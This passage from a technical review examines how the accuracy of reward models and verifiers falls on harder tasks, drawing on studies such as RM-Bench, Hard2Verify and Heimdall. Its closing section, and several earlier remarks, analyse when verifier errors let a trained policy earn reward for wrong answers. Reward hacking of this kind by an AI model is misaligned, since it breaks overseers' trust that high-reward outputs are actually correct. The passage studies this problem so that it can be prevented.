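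They then sampled 128 answers per question and compared several ways of choosing one. A majority vote takes the most common final answer. For best-of-128, the scores came from either the Skywork reward model or a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. The results on the 500 questions of MATH-500 are as follows, in percent of questions answered correctly:

| Level | Questions | Majority vote | Skywork reward model | Process reward model |
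|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 78.6 |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 21.8 |

Both reward models chose far fewer correct answers on the hard questions than on the easier ones. They still beat the majority vote on the hard questions, though they mostly did worse than it on the easier ones. Li and colleagues conclude that reward models can hurt performance on simple questions and help on difficult ones.

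Comparing a reward model with majority voting can mislead, because the vote's accuracy depends heavily on the solve rate. If 90 percent of the samples are correct, the vote is almost always right, and a reward model has little room to improve on it. If 5 percent are correct, the vote is almost always wrong unless the wrong answers are scattered over many different values, so a reward model has a lot of room to improve on it, even if it is no better at telling right from wrong than in the first case.

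The fall from 99.4 to 17.3 percent is just as ambiguous. Suppose that the scores of correct answers scatter around one value and those of wrong answers around a lower one, with the kind of random noise (known as Gumbel noise) that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. The odds that the top-scoring answer is correct are then approximately

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{1-a}$$

where p is the solve rate and a is the ranking accuracy within the question. If a is 70 percent on every question, the top answer is correct 95 percent of the time at a solve rate of 90 percent, but only 21 percent of the time at a solve rate of 10 percent.

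The table isn't enough to determine a, because real scores may not follow this model and many level 5 questions probably have solve rates well below 10 percent. But a reward model with constant ranking accuracy would show a fall about as large as the one Li and colleagues observed. Their data are therefore not evidence that the Skywork model got worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones as questions became harder.

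On the easy questions at level 1, at least nine out of ten of the policy's answers were correct, so picking one at random should be right about 90 percent of the time. Picking the answer that the process reward model scored highest was right 88.3 percent of the time. With 128 samples, even an easy question yields several wrong answers, and the reward model apparently gave one of these the top score on about one question in eight. Li and colleagues found that the wrong answers with the highest scores were usually ones that the policy rarely wrote.

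The pattern recurs on other sets of questions, though some of the differences rest on only a few correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the Skywork model trailed the vote on the three easiest levels and led on the two hardest. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, 130 of the 200 questions fell into level 5, where the reward model got five right (3.8 percent) and the vote got one (0.8 percent). Li and colleagues also split MATH-500 by the dataset's own difficulty ratings. The vote's accuracy fell from 93 percent on the easiest questions to 37 percent on the hardest, the Skywork model's from 86 to 38 percent, and the process reward model's from 79 to 46 percent.

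The decline is clearer in a table of ProcessBench scores that Li and colleagues include to show that their process reward models are representative. In ProcessBench, a verifier has to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that every step is right. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and on solutions without them, so it is low if either accuracy is low.

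The process reward model that did worst on easy questions in the table above scored 70.8 on solutions to GSM8K problems, 53.6 on MATH, 22.9 on OlympiadBench and 21.0 on Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set. Llama-3.1-70B, a general language model, fell less steeply, from 74.9 to 41.0. Unlike best-of-N, this measure doesn't depend directly on the policy's solve rate. But solutions to olympiad problems tend to have more steps, which makes it harder to name the exact step where a solution first goes wrong. Part of the decline may be due to this rather than to a weaker ability to tell good solutions from bad.

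### Hard subjects and hard prompts

Frick and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring ranking accuracy on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. They did not sort these pairs by solve rate, but their benchmarks differ in educational level. Nine reward models scored between 63 and 79 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and between 53 and 59 percent on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. Language models acting as judges also did worse on GPQA. Claude 3.5 dropped from 86 to 63 percent under the better of its two prompts.

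This fall in accuracy is probably partly real, but GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so lucky guesses count as correct. A reward model is marked wrong if it scores a well-reasoned wrong answer above a lucky guess. Lucky guesses are much rarer on MATH, where the policy has to produce the answer itself.

Subject matter can also affect accuracy more than difficulty level does. InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked 73 percent of pairs correctly on MATH but 44 percent on MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems, while Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B ranked 68 percent correctly on MATH and 74 percent on MBPP-Plus. The two models did better on different subjects, so no single ordering of the subjects by difficulty fits both.

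Reward models' average agreement with Chatbot Arena votes, however, did not fall on harder prompts. Frick and colleagues report agreement separately for 5,195 prompts classed as hard and for prompts classed as easy. Across the same 13 reward models as before, agreement averaged 61.1 percent on hard prompts and 60.7 percent on easy ones. Seven models did better on the hard prompts and six on the easy ones, and no difference exceeded three percentage points. The Skywork model did slightly worse on hard prompts, at 61.2 percent against 63.2 percent on easy ones.

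Several of their other measures were higher on hard prompts. One compares the win rates a reward model gives 20 language models with their win rates in the votes. The average correlation was 0.58 on hard prompts and 0.40 on easy ones. The correlation could rise even if the reward model gets the same share of single comparisons right, because the 20 language models may differ more in quality on hard prompts, which would make their win rates easier to predict.

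A user's vote is also a weak test of whether an answer is correct. A baseline that favors longer answers agreed with 59.7 percent of the votes on hard prompts and 59.2 percent on easy ones, nearly matching the average reward model. Because length alone predicts votes almost as well as a trained reward model does, this measure could hardly detect a decline in the ability to judge content. And when a request is too hard for users to check, any mistake they share with the reward model counts as agreement. The flat result is good evidence that reward models predict votes equally well on hard and easy prompts, but much weaker evidence that they recognise correct answers equally well.

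### Verifiers that write out a judgement

The most systematic test of difficulty, by Zhou and colleagues, used a different kind of verifier, an ordinary language model that reasons about an answer in writing and then judges it correct or incorrect. They tested 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o. Each of the 15 models answered problems and judged the answers of all 15. The test set contained 2,347 mathematics problems from eight benchmarks, 1,196 college-level questions from MMLU-Pro and 901 multiple-choice problems that test reasoning in natural language.

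The true-positive rate, the share of correct answers that the verifiers accepted, fell steadily from the easiest of the study's four difficulty groups to the hardest. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. Both results held across model families and in all three subject areas. The fall in the true-positive rate also appeared in further tests with reasoning models, which write at length before they answer.

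On harder problems, these verifiers rejected more correct answers without rejecting more wrong ones. If they had only become stricter, they would have rejected more of both. Instead, Youden's J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, fell, which means the verifiers became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones as difficulty increased.

On mathematics problems with average solve rates between 10 and 30 percent, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent, or a J of 0.30. Verifiers that were better at solving problems did little better. On natural-language reasoning problems with the same range of solve rates, the verifiers did worse than chance. On problems of medium difficulty, however, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's ability to solve problems.

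The answers in the four groups come from different mixes of models, which complicates the comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong answers from strong models are much harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those written by Qwen3-32B. Strong models make few mistakes on easy problems, so more of the wrong answers there come from weak models, which should make the rejection rate higher on easy problems than on hard ones. The rejection rate showed no such trend, so verifiers may even be somewhat better at catching a given model's mistakes on hard problems. The mix of models is less of a concern for the finding about correct answers. Correct answers to hard problems come mainly from strong models, and verifiers accept correct answers from strong models slightly more often, so the mix should have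 made the fall smaller.

Many of the verifiers solve the problem themselves and compare results. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to read the judgements, and it found a mistake in the verifier's own solution for 39.1 percent of the wrongly rejected answers in the hard group. A reward model that outputs only a score writes no solution that could contain such a mistake, so its accuracy might change differently as tasks get harder.

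Of a verifier's two kinds of error, only accepting wrong answers can lead to reward hacking, because a policy gains nothing when the verifier rejects a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues did not find that verifiers accept wrong answers more often on harder problems. They did find that this happens more often when the model writing the answers is stronger, which is a concern when a policy improves during training.

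### Proofs at olympiad level

The errors are in the opposite direction on some of the hardest material researchers have tested. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Most of the problems require an argument rather than a short final answer. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and judged 58 percent of the steps correct. They counted a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake or cited a result without enough justification.

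Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on these solutions. Six were process reward models and 23 were language models that write out a judgement of each step. Many did far worse than on ProcessBench, where the problems are easier and the solutions come from weaker models. At finding the first wrong step, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on these solutions. Llama-3.3-70B, which writes out its judgement, fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

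The weaker verifiers failed by approving nearly everything. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56 percent on single steps, and the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct and wrong steps was 25 percent. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps and 86 percent of the wrong ones, so a policy trained against such a verifier could easily earn reward for wrong steps.

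Pandit and colleagues examined the mistakes that one open model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, missed as a verifier. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but had proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases but left one out. The verifier approved both steps, but the human experts rejected them.

These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Zhou and colleagues, because Hard2Verify differs from ProcessBench in more than the difficulty of its problems. It also has solutions written by stronger models, more proofs, and stricter marking. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, wrong answers were harder to catch when stronger models wrote them. The shift to proofs may contribute too. A verifier that compares final answers will reject a correct solution whenever the verifier's own answer is wrong, but a proof has no final answer to compare,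 so a weak verifier may accept whatever reads plausibly. Comparing the two benchmarks can't separate these effects, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in accuracy is due to the problems being harder to solve.

Not every verifier's accuracy collapsed. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5 percent when judging single steps and 89.7 percent when judging whether a whole solution was free of errors. The best open model, gpt-oss-120B, reached 78.1 and 83.9 percent on the same two tasks, while the process reward models scored at most 64 and 67 percent.

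Pandit and colleagues also present evidence that checking remains easier than solving at this level. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own solutions. For each solution, they compared the share of steps that were correct (the solve rate) with the share on which the model's verdict matched the human experts' (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher for all three models on all but a few problems. This makes them somewhat optimistic that a verifier can be less capable than the model it checks.

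However, this comparison is easy to pass. A verifier that calls every step correct agrees with the experts on exactly the correct steps, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. To exceed the solve rate, it only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 overwhelmingly labelled steps as correct and could not identify the stronger models' errors, yet its verification rates were also above its solve rates. Verification rates above solve rates still count against the idea that models lose all ability to check their work on problems they cannot solve. But Pandit and colleagues did not compare difficulty levels within the benchmark, so the result does not show whether models check as well on these problems as on easier ones.

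### The tests side by side

In the table, "scalar" means reward models that output only numbers, and "written" means language models that write a judgement. The judges in the tests by Frick and colleagues are language models that compare two answers.

| Study | Verifier | What "harder" means | Measure | Effect of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Scalar | Style favors the wrong answer | Ranking accuracy | Large fall |
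| Frick and colleagues, votes | Scalar, and judges | Prompt classed as hard | Agreement with users | None on average |
| Frick and colleagues, checked answers | Scalar, and judges | Graduate science instead of school competitions | Ranking accuracy | Fall, partly due to lucky guesses |
| Li and colleagues, MATH-500 | Scalar | Low solve rate of the policy | Best-of-128 accuracy | Fall, but a gain relative to majority voting |
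| Li and colleagues, ProcessBench | Scalar (by step), and written | Problems from harder sources | Finding the first wrong step | Fall |
| Zhou and colleagues | Written | Low average solve rate of 15 models | True-positive rate; rejection of wrong answers | Fall; no consistent trend |
| Pandit and colleagues, against ProcessBench | Scalar (by step), and written | Olympiad proofs by stronger models | Finding the first wrong step | Large fall for many verifiers |
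| Pandit and colleagues, own solutions | Written | No comparison of difficulty levels | Verification rate against solve rate | Checking beats solving |

The evidence that reward models rank answers less accurately on harder tasks is strongest when "harder" means that style favors the wrong answer. This evidence comes from scalar reward models, and the design of RM-Bench rules out most other explanations. When "harder" means a low solve rate, the best evidence comes from verifiers that write out a judgement, and it shows that they get worse at recognising correct answers rather than at catching wrong ones.

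The effect of the solve rate remains unsettled for the scalar reward models that are standard in RLHF, because none of these tests measures their ranking accuracy within problems at different solve rates. The experiment by Li and colleagues comes close. It produced 128 answers to every question, each with a score and a known final answer. These data could test the claim directly for the Skywork model by showing how often, at each of the five levels, a correct answer outscored a wrong answer to the same question. Questions where all 128 answers were right or all were wrong could not be used.

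## Finding why accuracy falls

A reward model that ranks answers badly on hard tasks may have been trained on wrong labels or on too few hard tasks. It may also be unable to solve the problems, or rely on a feature that tends to accompany correct answers only on easier tasks. The remedy depends on the cause. Collecting more hard examples, for instance, won't help if labelers mislabel them.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
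|---|---|---|
| Labels are wrong more often on hard tasks | Have experts relabel a sample, then retrain on the corrected labels | Retraining helps most on hard tasks |
| Hard tasks are missing from the training data | Train one reward model with them and one without | The first ranks answers to hard tasks better |
| The verifier cannot solve the problem | Judge the same answers with and without a reference answer | The reference helps most on hard tasks |
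| The verifier relies on a shortcut | Hold the shortcut fixed | Accuracy no longer falls with difficulty |

Several causes can lower accuracy at once, so each test should measure how much of the fall it removes. The last two tests usually need no retraining, so they are the easiest to start with.

### Wrong labels

People who can't solve a problem often can't tell which of two answers to it is better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, notes that annotators may lack expertise in some mathematics and coding problems, and that non-specialists could not easily tell which answer was better in some pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in common RLHF datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50 percent, the point at which labels carry no information. It adds that complex or ambiguous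 prompts lead to more disagreement, but its estimates cover whole datasets, so they don't show how quickly errors increase with difficulty.

Random labeling errors do less damage than errors labelers share. Suppose careful labelers would prefer answer A 90 percent of the time, and a quarter of the labels then flip at random. A is now preferred in 70 percent of the labels. The Bradley-Terry score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, but A still ranks first, and with enough data a reward model would learn the right order. But if most labelers make the same mistake, the worse answer is preferred in most labels, and more data only reinforces the wrong order.

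Data is limited in practice, so random errors matter too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained on deliberately corrupted labels. When half the labels were arbitrary, making about a quarter of all labels wrong, accuracy was 75.7 percent on RewardBench and 62.9 percent on RM-Bench. Accuracy fell only slightly on safety but more on reasoning and difficult chat prompts. Label errors could therefore reduce accuracy more on hard tasks than on easy ones, even if they were equally common in both.

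The test therefore has two steps. Relabeling shows whether the original labels were wrong more often on hard tasks, and retraining on the corrected labels shows whether those errors affected accuracy. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that judge answers about images, offers a procedure for relabeling. Three experts judge whether each of two answers is correct and then which is better, and they are told to focus on major errors and omissions. The benchmark leaves out pairs on which all three disagree or the majority sees a tie. A diagnosis should count those pairs separately, because they may have no right label.

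The benchmark paid its experts 250 dollars an hour. If each judgement took 15 minutes and each pair needed three judgements, relabeling 200 easy and 200 hard pairs would cost 75,000 dollars. That sample is just about large enough to detect a difference of 10 points in how often the experts overturn the labels. If they overturned 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard ones, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points.

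Experts also make mistakes. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts answer 89.8 percent of questions correctly on the exam benchmark MMLU but at most 72 percent on GPQA. Where answer keys exist, they are a better check than expert judgment.

### Hard tasks missing from the training data

Even perfect labels may not help if they all belong to easy tasks. Easy-to-hard generalization is the extent to which a model trained on easy tasks also does well on hard ones. Hase and colleagues measured it on question answering with what they call the supervision gap recovered:

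$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms measure accuracy on hard questions, but one is for a model trained on easy questions, one for a model trained on hard questions and one for a model trained on neither. If accuracy were 58 percent with easy training, 60 percent with hard training and 50 percent with none, easy training would recover 80 percent of the gap. Hase and colleagues found that training the language model Llama-2-70b on easy questions usually recovered between 70 and 100 percent. This held for several ways of training, from putting ten worked examples in the prompt to updating some of the model's weights.

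Recovery declined as the difference in difficulty grew. Using eighth-grade science questions as examples in the prompt recovered 74 percent of the gap on college science and mathematics, while using third-grade questions recovered 57 percent. Hase and colleagues suggest that a little training on easy data draws out knowledge the model already has, rather than teaching it new skills.

These experiments tested how well models answer questions, but one of the methods closely resembles a reward model. It fed each question with each possible answer into a language model, trained a linear function to turn the model's internal state into a score, and picked the highest-scoring answer. Unlike usual reward model training, it left the language model itself unchanged.

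When recovery is high, adding hard training examples would gain little. Accuracy can still be lower on hard tasks than on easy ones, but the remaining fall must have another cause. Adding hard examples can even hurt if their labels are worse. In another experiment by Hase and colleagues, hard questions had twice the labeling error rate of easy ones. Once the rates reached 10 percent for easy questions and 20 percent for hard ones, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones did.

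*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) directly tested reward models on MATH, whose problems are rated from level 1 to 5 in difficulty. The reward models were trained on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3 and scored solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. Some were trained to predict whether each step was correct, some whether the final answer was correct, and some both.

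Sun and colleagues added up the reward model's scores for all the solutions that reached each answer, then chose the answer with the highest total. In one level 5 problem, a robot that travels 1 kilometre in 2.5 hours crosses a hallway in 90 seconds. The hallway is 10 metres long, but 139 of the policy's solutions gave 36, the result of dividing 90 by 2.5 without converting units, and only 99 gave 10. The scores totalled 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10, so the method chose the correct answer even though more solutions gave the wrong one.

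With 1,024 samples per problem, a 34-billion-parameter policy reached 52.5 percent on MATH-500 this way. Policies of that size trained on easy problems reached between 43 and 46 percent with a majority vote over 256 samples. The advantage over majority voting was larger on hard problems, and Sun and colleagues conclude that reward models generalise from easy to hard problems better than policies do. As with the results of Li and colleagues, however, a larger advantage over majority voting is not evidence that the reward model ranks solutions to hard problems as well as solutions to easy ones.

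They found a similar benefit in programming. A reward model trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs generated by a 34-billion-parameter policy for each problem. Compared with a single sample from the same policy, this raised the share of fully correct programs from 3.3 to 10.7 percent on interview-level problems, and from 0 to 3 percent on 100 competition problems.

Reinforcement learning gave much smaller gains on hard mathematics. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Rewards came from an answer key for easy problems and only from the reward model for hard ones. They ran the experiment with two training sets, PRM800K and MetaMath. The table gives accuracy in percent.

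| Training set | Method | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Imitation of easy solutions | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| PRM800K | PPO on easy problems, answer key only | 42.0 | 14.1 |
| PRM800K | PPO on all problems, with reward model | 45.4 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath | Imitation of easy solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath | PPO on easy problems, answer key only | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| MetaMath | PPO on all problems, with reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 |

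The overall accuracies imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the total gain on them was about seven problems with PRM800K and three with MetaMath. Most of the gain with PRM800K came without the reward model. With direct preference optimisation, adding hard problems to the MetaMath set lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0 to 10.7 percent. The hard answers did play a part in training, because Sun and colleagues chose when to stop by accuracy on a validation set that included hard problems.

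The best MetaMath policies scored 34.0 percent overall, slightly higher than an earlier system trained on all five levels, which scored 33.0 percent. This suggests that leaving out the hard problems did not reduce accuracy much, but the two systems may differ in other ways. A cleaner test would be to train two reward models on the same number of pairs, including hard problems for only one of them.

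Later experiments with policies are less encouraging but inconclusive. Kordi and colleagues divided each of six datasets into ten bins by how hard the questions were for thousands of language models, then fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time. Accuracy improved most in neighbouring bins and less in distant ones, where it sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning. They argue that earlier studies overestimated generalization because human measures of difficulty group together questions that are easy and hard for models.

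The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues used plain fine-tuning, the only method in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) with which models trained on simpler instances of a task did not improve on more complex ones. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on easier problems by reinforcement learning also failed to generalise to harder ones. None of these three experiments trained a reward model on easy tasks and tested it on hard ones, so the results of Sun and colleagues still need a modern replication.

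Someone with a particular reward model can run the direct comparison. Both training sets should be the same size and use answers from the same policies, and the labels should come from answer keys so that wrong labels don't distort the result. If both models have the same ranking accuracy within hard problems, missing data is not the cause.

### Problems that the verifier cannot solve

Language models that are better at solving problems are generally better at judging answers to them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares the two abilities across 21 models, scoring judgements by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. A verifier's F1 rose with its own solving accuracy whether it judged its own answers, a related model's or an unrelated model's.

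This correlation doesn't prove that a verifier has to solve the problem, since a stronger model may be better at both solving and verifying for the same reason. The verifiers that Zhou and colleagues studied often did solve the problem first, but this is only one way to check an answer.

The proof by Razin and colleagues that a model can learn to check what it cannot produce concerns a language model that serves as its own reward model. Its reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

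$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

so an answer scores well if training has made it more probable than it was at the start. Such a model seems to need to become good at writing correct answers in order to score them highly. The theorem shows that it can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one even if

$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{start}}(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

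where C(x) is the set of correct answers. Say the starting model writes a correct answer once in a million attempts, β is 0.1 and δ is 0.5. Multiply the probability of every correct answer by e⁵, which is about 148, and rescale so that all probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling shifts every reward by the same amount, so each correct answer now scores exactly 0.5 above each wrong one. The model is a perfect verifier by the earlier definition, but it still writes a correct answer at most once in about 6,700 attempts.

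The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment shows that training can produce something close to this. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, on graphs that each had at least one valid round trip. Every answer listed the vertices in some order. As its own reward model, Pythia-1B ranked every training pair and nearly every test pair correctly, but it produced no valid round trip, even for the graphs it had trained on.

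Checking a round trip only requires looking up whether each vertex in the list connects to the next. A bare final answer to a mathematics problem can't be checked this way, and confirming it may take as much work as solving the problem. A worked solution falls in between, because a verifier can check each step without knowing how to find the next one. The theorem shows that a good verifier can exist without being able to solve the problem, but not that training will find one for every task.

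Comparing a verifier's accuracy on the same set of answers with and without a reference answer helps show which case applies. Suppose that without the reference, Youden's J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) is 0.7 on easy problems and 0.3 on hard ones. If the reference raises both to about 0.85, the verifier's inability to solve the hard problems plausibly explains the gap. If it raises J to only 0.5 on the hard problems, something else is also wrong.

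Verifiers can make mistakes even when they see a reference answer. *AutoVerifier* (2026) achieves 93.05 percent accuracy across four benchmarks that provide one. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a match. For instance, 1 + 3.14 is a wrong answer to an exact problem whose reference is 1 + π, but it may be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value.

The reference answer can also hide other faults. A verifier that normally favors long answers may do well only because it can now compare final answers. So it also helps to check whether, among problems of similar difficulty, the verifier is more accurate on those it can solve. This second check also works for scalar reward models, which usually haven't learned to use a reference answer. The reward model's underlying language model can attempt the problems in its place.

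### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training labels but doesn't itself make an answer good. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) names length and politeness as examples. A shortcut makes accuracy fall with difficulty only if it predicts the better answer less reliably on hard tasks. If the longer answer is better in 75 percent of easy pairs and 50 percent of hard pairs, a reward model that always prefers the longer answer will drop from 75 percent accuracy to chance.

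A verifier can also use a problem's apparent difficulty as a shortcut. Policies usually get easy problems right and hard ones wrong, so the verifier can do well by accepting answers to problems that look easy and rejecting the rest. Shi and Jin (2025) describe in *Heimdall* how they tried to prevent this when training a verifier for competition mathematics.

Shi and Jin had a language model write 16 solutions to each problem and used a program to compare the final answers with the answer key. Their verifier, Heimdall, read a problem and a solution, reasoned step by step and gave a verdict. They trained it using PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. They removed problems whose solutions were all correct or all wrong, because these teach the verifier to recognise a problem's difficulty instead of finding the error in a solution.

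Suppose a third of the problems have only correct solutions, a third have only wrong ones, and a third have equal numbers of both. A verifier that judges solutions only by how hard the problem is will be right on all of the first two groups and half of the third, or 83 percent overall. Without the first two groups, its accuracy drops to 50 percent, and it would have to use the content of the solutions to do better.

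Heimdall's accuracy in judging solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 62.5 to 94.5 percent during training. The filter accounted for only part of this rise. Training without it gave worse results, and the gap grew as training continued. A majority vote over 64 verdicts on each solution raised accuracy to 97.5 percent. Since Shi and Jin used AIME 2024 to choose the final version, the 96.0 percent accuracy with the same voting method on AIME 2025 is a better estimate of performance on new problems.

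Even these figures don't completely rule out the shortcut, because the test sets kept every problem and recognising hard ones could still improve accuracy. The filter also leaves in problems with 15 correct solutions and one wrong one, on which a verifier that always accepts is right 94 percent of the time. Using equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions to each problem would remove this incentive. Other evidence suggests that Heimdall learned to find errors. Although it trained only on problems with explicit final answers, human experts found that it caught most of the issues in difficult proofs. Difficulty alone also doesn't explain its failures, since it misjudged 17 of 64 solutions to a problem that the solver got right 67 percent of the time.

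Scalar reward models are usually trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which compares answers to the same prompt, so recognising hard prompts does nothing to reduce the loss. This gives some protection against learning to judge an answer by the difficulty of its prompt. Reward models trained on separate right-or-wrong labels lack this protection, and Heimdall would have lacked it too without the filter. A verifier that has learned this shortcut will separate right answers from wrong ones much better when answers to different problems are pooled than when it compares answers to the same problem.

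Other shortcuts can be tested with matched pairs. To test for length, one can compare only answers of nearly equal length at each level of difficulty. To test for style, one can rewrite both answers in the same format, as Liu and colleagues did for RM-Bench. One can also change the suspected shortcut while keeping the content fixed, as Razin and colleagues did by having answers paraphrased or translated. On those answers, language models used as their own reward models generally did worse than models with a dedicated score output. When the subject changed to mathematics or code instead, they did as well or better. A reward model can therefore depend heavily on wording and still do well on a new subject, so each suspected shortcut needs its own test.

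## Working out when errors lead to reward hacking

Whether a reward model's mistakes lead to reward hacking depends largely on whether they follow a pattern that the policy can reproduce. Some mistakes only slow training or waste samples, because the policy cannot learn to write the answers that benefit from them. If the policy can learn to write those answers, a mistake that at first affects only one answer in a hundred can come to dominate training. A reward model that makes more mistakes on hard tasks therefore does not necessarily cause reward hacking there.

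### Errors without a pattern

Best-of-N is the simplest case, because it involves no training. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse it with a Gaussian model. Each answer has a true quality G and a score P. Both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The expected quality of the highest-scoring of N answers is then

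$$E[G_{\text{best}}] = \rho \cdot E[\max(P_1, \dots, P_N)]$$

The proof splits quality into a part that the score reflects and a part that it doesn't:

$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\, Z$$

where Z is noise unrelated to the score. Picking the top-scoring answer selects for a high P but not for a high or low Z, so Z averages zero in the chosen answer.

With 16 samples, the highest score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the top-scoring sample therefore gains 1.41 standard deviations of true quality if the reward model's correlation with true quality is 0.8, and 0.53 if it is 0.3. Under these assumptions, the two correlations correspond to ranking accuracies of about 80 and 60 percent. The weaker reward model still does better than a random choice, and more samples always improve its result. However, it would need about half a million samples to match the stronger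 one with 16.

Reddy M and Karmakar point out that the Gaussian model predicts that quality will rise more slowly but never fall. A fall requires a different kind of error. They also found that correlation, which describes the fit across all answers and not just the top-scoring few, predicted actual results poorly. In one set of synthetic programming tasks, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32 percent of what a perfect verifier did with 4,096 samples. Language models judging real programs had a correlation of about 0.12 but achieved 74 percent with 32 samples.

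### Random errors during training

*Rate or Fate?* analyses how random verifier errors affect a policy trained on the verifier's verdicts. It focuses on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models on verifiable rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, and the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely.

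Suppose that the verifier accepts correct answers at one fixed rate and wrong answers at another, with Youden's J as the difference. After GRPO's adjustment, correct answers earn on average J/σ more than wrong ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If w is the share of the policy's answers that are wrong and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2$$

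Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. If J is positive, wrong answers disappear. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. The size of J affects only the speed, and a J of 0.5 means training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

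The equation also implies that hard problems are slow to learn even with a perfect verifier. Learning speed is then proportional to [w(1−w)]^1.5, where w is the solve rate, so learning is about 127 times slower at a solve rate of 1 percent than at 50 percent. At a solve rate of zero, the policy learns nothing because it never produces a correct answer to reinforce.

To test the theory, *Rate or Fate?* trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems before training. All rates in the table are percentages.

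| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 90 | 20 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 60 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The results change direction at zero, as predicted. They don't show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one, because training stopped after two passes through the problems.

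In the two runs with a J of 0.3, accepting wrong answers also did more damage than rejecting correct ones, and σ helps explain why. When about 87 percent of answers are wrong, a high false-positive rate adds much more noise to the rewards than an equally high false-negative rate. At the same J, learning on hard problems can therefore be slower if the errors come from accepting wrong answers.

Other experiments with random errors often find only mild losses. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates in a programming task. The highest average test reward during training was 0.892 with both rates at 5 percent and 0.851 with both at 40 percent. Most settings had only one run, and recording each run's peak makes the noisy runs look better.

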